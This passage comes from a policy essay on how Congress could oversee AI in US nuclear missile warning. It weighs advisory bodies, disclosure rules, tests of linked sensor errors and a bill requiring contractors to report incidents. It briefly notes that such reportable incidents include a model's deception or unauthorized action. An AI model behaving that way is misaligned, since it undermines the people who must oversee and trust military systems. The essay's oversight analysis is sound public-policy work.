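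These rules do little if the Pentagon can ignore them. The anthropologist Roberto González asked Responsible Statecraft what penalties anyone would face for breaking the proposed laws, and neither bill specifies any. Congress can instead withhold money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Congress limited funds for a program that links sensors and commanders across the armed forces until the secretary supplied a framework for measuring progress. Congress could also withhold money for AI in missile warning until it received the test results.

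### The committee that is supposed to look ahead

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is responsible for the department's forecasting under a law reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its members must analyze where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", assess what adversaries may do with it, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. They must also consider how commanders could override AI, but the law asks for safeguards on human decision-making only "to the extent practical".

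The law's list of members leaves out Strategic Command and the weapons-testing office, although the secretary may add representatives of other parts of the department. The secretary may also add people from "innovation centers" in a network that the law defines to include companies and universities, so a few outsiders might join. Nothing requires the members to consult professional forecasters of AI progress.

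They must also forecast progress toward artificial general intelligence, which the law doesn't define, although Kraus notes that an earlier version did. Without a definition, members could disagree about whether a forecast had come true. They could avoid this by predicting specific abilities, such as whether a model will be able to merge two sensor feeds without linking their errors, and giving each prediction a date and a probability.

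The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders can later check its predictions. The report is due on January 31, 2027, too late for the defense act that Congress was negotiating in December 2026 but in time for the next one. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 with no further report to write. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to use letters, hearings and briefings to keep it working during those eleven months. An updated forecast would be worth requesting, since models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months.

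### Precaution and its price

The argument for precaution is that if Congress keeps a good program out of the warning system, it can add the program later, but it cannot undo a nuclear war that a bad program helped start.

Even a promising program might deserve a delay, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose new software would probably halve the number of serious false alarms, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would make them ten times as common. Serious false alarms would then rise by 45% on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45), even though the software is very likely an improvement. If the chance of a flaw were only 3%, they would fall by about a fifth on average. The break-even point is close to 5%. Two experts who agree on everything else could therefore give opposite advice because one thinks a hidden flaw is slightly more likely, and testing may not be able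 to show which of them is right.

The case against a ban is that the present system also makes mistakes. Austin Long thinks a good model might make fewer, and the Federation's memo suggests that AI could process warning data faster, giving leaders more time. Suppose the current system gives a serious false alarm every 19 years and AI would prevent half of them. A five-year delay would then carry about a one-in-eight chance of a serious false alarm that AI would have prevented. Most false alarms don't lead to war, whether they come from the current system or a flawed program. Counting the danger of new software while treating the old system as safe is the same kind of error the planners made when they left out fire.

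This argument is stronger against broader bans. It is a strong objection to the House of Lords committee's proposal to prohibit AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, but a weak one to Slotkin's ban, which would not cover warning software.

Congress could set different rules for warning software that adds to existing systems and software that replaces equipment or staff. A program that provides an additional check on alarms could enter service after ordinary testing, because officers would still have the original feeds if it failed. The Pentagon would need specific approval before it removed a sensor display, merged two feeds into one or cut the staff who compare them. Officers might still come to trust the program and stop looking at the raw data. Congress could therefore require crews to practice regularly with the program switched off, and bar the Pentagon from retiring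 the old displays until crews had shown that they could still work without it.

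## How should the consultation be organized?

To set different rules for warning software that adds a check and warning software that replaces one, Congress needs experts to tell it which kind a program is and whether crews can still work without it. Congress could leave that to military officers and weapons-laboratory scientists with security clearances, give AI companies a central role, rely on a permanent body of independent scientists, or consult each expert community on the questions in its own field.

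### Four designs

Cleared insiders can already see the error records, so they could start work at once, and an adversary would learn little from their discussions. Unlike outside experts, they also answer to elected leaders for the result. The Pentagon's AI futures steering committee largely follows this design. According to DefenseScoop (2025), its report must assess the resources the department needs for AI, so the officials who judge advanced AI will help make the case for buying it. The main danger is that one organization chooses a program, tests it and tells Congress that it works. If that organization has no way to measure linked errors, no one involved may notice the gap.

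The best argument for giving AI companies a central role comes from the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable. Several participants said that although Washington likes to compare AI to the Manhattan Project, the government is not the main builder of today's models and can't manage them through secrecy or direct control. A company could warn a committee still writing a rule about this year's model that next year's will behave differently. Participants also wanted companies to set their own limits on AI in launch decisions. But AI companies have conflicts of interest, most have never seen a warning officer's screen, and a traditional contractor may build the software instead.

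A standing scientific body would retain knowledge that Congress loses when members and staff leave, such as why two sensors must fail independently. Its experts could also keep a set of difficult test cases and try them on each new version of a program. Congress has had no such permanent staff of its own since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. However, a permanent body needs a permanent sponsor, who may not like its findings. Its scientists may also come to treat the choice of how much risk to accept as a technical matter.

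Asking each expert community about its own field makes the best use of what it knows and stops a famous witness from answering every question. However, this is the slowest design, and because no profession is responsible for the question of linked errors, the seven communities' answers may not combine into a complete one, even if each is honest. A chairman could also consult every community but follow only the advice of a friend.

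This last design is the best of the four for writing a rule, provided someone is assigned to combine the answers. A standing body could supply that person. Evidence from insiders and companies is indispensable, but they would be judging their own work.

### Who could do this work now?

| Body | Members | Access to secrets | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Technology, and Innovation Board | 33 people from the military, universities and business | The Pentagon decides what to show them | The Pentagon appoints them and sets their questions |
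| JASON | Mostly academic scientists | Members can hold clearances | Private group that relies on a Pentagon sponsor |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) technology staff | Career analysts and engineers | Cleared staff, with a legal right to most agency records | Works for Congress |
| National Academies | Unpaid experts chosen for each study | Some members hold clearances for secret studies | Private nonprofit, though agencies pay for many studies |
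| Operational test office | Pentagon civilians and officers | Sees the systems it tests | Inside the Pentagon, but reports to Congress as well as the secretary |

The Pentagon created the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board in January 2026 by merging the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, according to Aerospace America, an aerospace engineering magazine. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, did detailed technical studies. The newer Defense Innovation Board had members mainly from business and gave broader advice. The merged board's first two topics are a test facility on Kwajalein Atoll and how to organize the secretary's office for faster software development. Will Roper, who served on the innovation board, said such groups can be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger", depending on how hard the members work and whether Pentagon leaders want the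 advice.

Both chambers of Congress have proposed writing the board into law. The U.S. Senate committee's June draft allows up to 50 unpaid members, who would advise senior Pentagon officials "in response to taskings". The draft does not list Congress among those they would advise. A term can last four years, but the department must renew it annually, so a member who criticized a warning program could lose the seat within a year. The December print from the U.S. House of Representatives has a section with the same title, though its wording may differ.

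The House print and the Senate draft also have a section on JASON. The Senate version would move the group's sponsorship from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon would cover the overhead costs of JASON's assessments and could arrange for other agencies that regularly use the group to pay a share. Steadier funding would help. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reported that the Pentagon ended JASON's contract in 2019 while the National Nuclear Security Administration was planning three studies with the group, including one on detecting nuclear detonations. Congress wrote an arrangement with JASON into the defense act for the following fiscal year.

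The change of sponsor would put JASON under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. His office already handles the new board, and Senator Gillibrand's bill would have contractors send their incident reports to that office. It could then influence what both scientific groups study and also be the first to learn of failures. Congress could reduce this risk by leaving JASON with its present sponsor, or by letting the armed services committees put questions to the group directly.

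GAO is better placed to serve Congress because it works for Congress, and has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. But secrecy can delay its findings until they are no longer useful in public debate. In April 2025 it issued a classified report showing that the Minuteman III missile could stay in service longer. The public version came out on September 10, after the House committee had approved that year's defense act, which included money for the replacement missile.

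The National Academies are suited to questions that can wait, such as how to estimate the rate of a failure nobody has seen. Outside experts review their reports before publication, which improves them but adds to the delay. A study often takes more than a year, so a committee with a bill due in the summer would have to rely on an existing one.

If Congress can strengthen only one of these bodies, it should probably choose the operational test office, which faces the two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported. The other four mostly interpret evidence that others must produce.

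### A law that requires balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the executive branch. Each group's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the group's functions. The law also requires safeguards to keep special interests and the appointing official from improperly influencing the advice. Meetings are normally open to the public, but officials can close them to discuss secrets.

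The reference to functions gives agencies a lot of discretion over whom to appoint. A board on radar maintenance doesn't need a survivor of Hiroshima, but an official can also define a board's function narrowly enough to leave out most critics. The General Services Administration oversees the system but can't veto an agency's appointments.

Courts have enforced the balance rule unevenly. In 1989 three appeals judges in Washington disagreed about a food safety committee. One thought it was balanced, one thought it was unlawful, and one thought the law gave judges no usable standard. In 2020 a federal judge there found that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had violated the rule. The commission had almost finished by then, and the judge let it publish its report with a notice about the violation.

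The Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary on strategy, shows how much the balance rule allows. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026) reported its new members on June 29. At least eight of the 15 have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. One is the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs several companies with Pentagon contracts. The problem is old, since the same article reports that nine of the 30 members in 2003 had ties to defense contractors, though the two counts use different definitions. It also says some of the new members are skeptical of foreign wars, so the board may have some balance of political opinion and still lack the professions a nuclear AI rule needs. sUAS News'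 *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026) lists Charles Richard, a retired admiral who once led Strategic Command, but neither it nor the Responsible Statecraft article identifies a member who tests AI models or studies how officers use them.

Appointing a balanced panel also doesn't protect its members from being removed later. Hegseth purged the previous panel in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. In December 2020 an earlier defense secretary fired half of the Defense Business Board, according to Blank (2020), one of the remaining members. He explained that such boards serve at the secretary's pleasure. The Biden administration then suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021) urged it to ensure that their members met high ethical standards.

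The law exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials, so the AI futures steering committee would probably be exempt unless the secretary added outsiders. It also doesn't apply to hearings in Congress, so an armed services committee can legally limit its witnesses to people who agree with its chairman.

### What Congress lacks

Members also have trouble using the advice they get. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Representative John Garamendi, writing as a member of the House Armed Services Committee, writes that military visitors arrive at his office with teams of uniformed and civilian professionals, while arms control groups have far fewer people and less access. He says the committee gets its intelligence briefings mainly from the Pentagon's own Defense Intelligence Agency, although the State Department's intelligence bureau might disagree. Aides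 in House members' personal offices can't hold the clearance needed for many secret briefings, while the Senate allows one such aide per office. Supporters of existing policy can therefore say that secret information proves them right, and a skeptical member may have no adviser who can check.

Garamendi wants fewer nuclear weapons and has often lost votes on the subject, so he has reason to blame the process. Some of his colleagues heard the same evidence and disagreed with him. But readers can check what he writes about clearances, and his example of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, is persuasive. In 2014 Congress required the National Nuclear Security Administration to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2027. Three years later the agency concluded that it couldn't reach that rate before 2033, but Congress moved the deadline only to 2030.

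Members could make the same kind of mistake in a rule on AI if they chose a false-alarm rate before asking whether anyone could measure it. One member can sometimes prevent such a mistake. Representative David Hobson, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the weapons laboratories, blocked an earlier pit factory because nobody had adequately linked its output to the size of the arsenal.

Garamendi wants Congress to hear from more people outside the nuclear establishment and to spend longer questioning its assumptions. He notes that an early hearing on the president's launch authority took four days, while one in 2017 took a few hours. More witnesses won't help much if each gets five minutes. A small staff with the right clearances that could send written questions and follow up on the answers would probably do more good than another panel.

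### Making advice easier to check

Disclosure of interests is the easiest tool to use. House rules already require witnesses from outside government to report relevant federal contracts and payments from foreign governments. A committee could also ask about shares, consulting clients and donors, since a witness who owned stock in a company that builds warning systems might otherwise not mention it. Many outside members of Pentagon boards file financial disclosures, but the public usually can't see them. A committee can use disclosures to decide which advice to examine more closely, but not to determine whether that advice is wrong.

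Outside reviewers with security clearances can check claims that the public can't, but they aren't free to publish what they find, and the department whose program they criticize may control their access. A committee could choose the reviewers itself, place them with GAO, and require a written explanation if the Pentagon withdrew anyone's access. Reviewers also need vetting. In a background paper for the Federation's roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recommends extending the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons, as AI spreads into command systems. He acknowledges that the program has had lapses.

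Joint testing by developers and operators would produce knowledge that neither group has now. The Federation suggests new ways for operators, evaluators, companies and the national laboratories to work together securely, including joint red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses. But the developers and the command may both want the program to pass, so they may choose easy cases. The test office or an outside reviewer should pick the cases instead, and keep some secret from the developers until the day of the test.

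Written dissents help members of Congress see disagreements among experts that a compromise text could hide. In a 2002 intelligence estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not stop the war, so a dissent is useful only if members read it. The Senate draft would let subcommittees of the new Pentagon board report only to the full board. Congress could require the board to attach any minority view to its report and send both to the armed services committees.

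The Federation also proposes permanent channels between the government, AI developers, military operators, national laboratories and outside experts. They would carry incident reports and technical briefings, and support regular "Track 1.5" talks, in which officials meet outside experts unofficially. Allied governments would join exchanges on definitions and testing from the start. The channels would help with the translation problem, but the proposal doesn't say which office would run them or who would have a right to join. Regular private contact gives companies influence as well as knowledge, so Congress should at least require a public list of the meetings, their participants and their subjects.

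### Making contractors report

Senator Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Congress would make reporting mandatory. The Pentagon would have to put a reporting clause in new contracts with makers of designated large AI models, starting 30 days after the bill became law, and add it to existing contracts within 90 days. The last column of the table includes the seven days the secretary would have to tell Congress.

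| What the contractor discovers | Contractor's deadline | Latest that Congress should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model, foreign attempts to steal or influence it, a supply-chain compromise, or tampering with training data or safeguards | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model | 7 days | 14 days |
| Another incident that the secretary considers urgent | None stated | 7 days after the report |

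Contractors would have to report which model was affected, what they suspected had happened, how it might affect military operations and what they had done about it. They would add details as they learned more. The deadlines are demanding, since a company may not understand a strange behavior within a week, but the first report only has to include what the company knows by then. The bill also requires the Pentagon to publish examples of reportable incidents, which should reduce trivial reports.

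The duty would work better for a stolen model than for a mistaken missile warning. Most of the behaviors the bill names involve things like deception, cyberattacks or unauthorized action. A false alarm might count under the final phrase, which covers other behavior that poses a significant risk to military operations, but a company could argue otherwise. The company might also never learn of the mistake, because it often can't see how the military uses its model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to notify Congress when the department discovers an incident.

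The list of offices that must receive the reports omits Strategic Command and the operational test office, although the secretary may add them. The deadline for telling Congress also mistakenly refers to reports under subsection (b), which is about guidance, instead of subsection (c), which contains the reports. The drafters could fix all of this in a few lines by naming false and missed warnings as reportable incidents, adding the two offices and correcting the reference.

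### Ninety days to write a rule

Suppose a contractor has built a program that merges satellite and radar data for missile warning, and a congressional committee has 90 days to draft a rule on such software. On the first day, the staff ask the Pentagon for its records of past false alarms, since these will take the longest to arrive. They also borrow two cleared analysts from GAO and find two JASON members who already hold clearances, because new clearances might not come through in time. These four question every technical witness and combine the answers.

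| Days | Whom the committee hears | On what question |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Survivors, other citizens and deterrence analysts | Should leaders be able to launch on warning at all, and is a needless alert worse than a late one? |
| 11–25 | Warning officers and sensor engineers | What reaches the screen, how often does each sensor err, and what would the program replace? |
| 26–40 | The contractor's engineers, an AI company, and researchers with no contract | How does the model fail, and could one fault affect both feeds? |
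| 41–60 | The test office and psychologists, working with duty crews | What do officers do when the program is wrong? |
| 61–70 | Lawyers and diplomats | Does the draft cover this program, and would other nuclear states believe it? |
| 71–80 | Everyone again, in writing | What is wrong with the draft? |
| 81–90 | The members debate among themselves | How much risk is acceptable? |

The committee hears citizens and survivors first so that they can challenge its questions. It hears the officers before the developers because it needs to know what a program would replace before it can ask useful questions about the program's failures.

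By day 40 the engineers should be able to measure linked errors. Suppose the Pentagon has records of 200 false satellite alarms, with radar data from the same moments. The engineers replay the radar data through the program. If it wrongly finds a missile 20 times, it repeats 10% of the satellites' errors. With the invented figures used earlier, a double alarm would then have only a 9% chance of being real, which would be a strong reason to forbid the merger. If the program repeats none of the errors, that would be only a weak reason to approve the merger, because with 200 cases the true rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a double alarm would have about a 40% chance of being real.

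For the next test, 20 crews work with the program and 20 without it, and each crew faces ten planted false alarms in an exercise. If the crews with the program report 30 of their 200 false alarms as attacks, and the crews without it report 10 of their 200, the program has tripled the rate of this mistake. That would be evidence that a requirement for human control wasn't working.

With results like these, the committee might let the Pentagon use AI as an additional check but forbid it to spend money on merging or removing the separate satellite and radar displays. The ban would last until the test office had told both armed services committees how often the program repeats one sensor's errors on the other and how crews respond when the program is wrong. A sensor engineer who thinks merging the displays would save minutes could submit a dissent, which the members would read before voting.

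Committees rarely get 90 days for one provision. If the staff have only an afternoon, they should meet in closed session with a warning officer, the contractor's test engineer and a cleared reviewer who has no stake in the program, and ask them together what would happen if both sensors seemed to agree and both were wrong.
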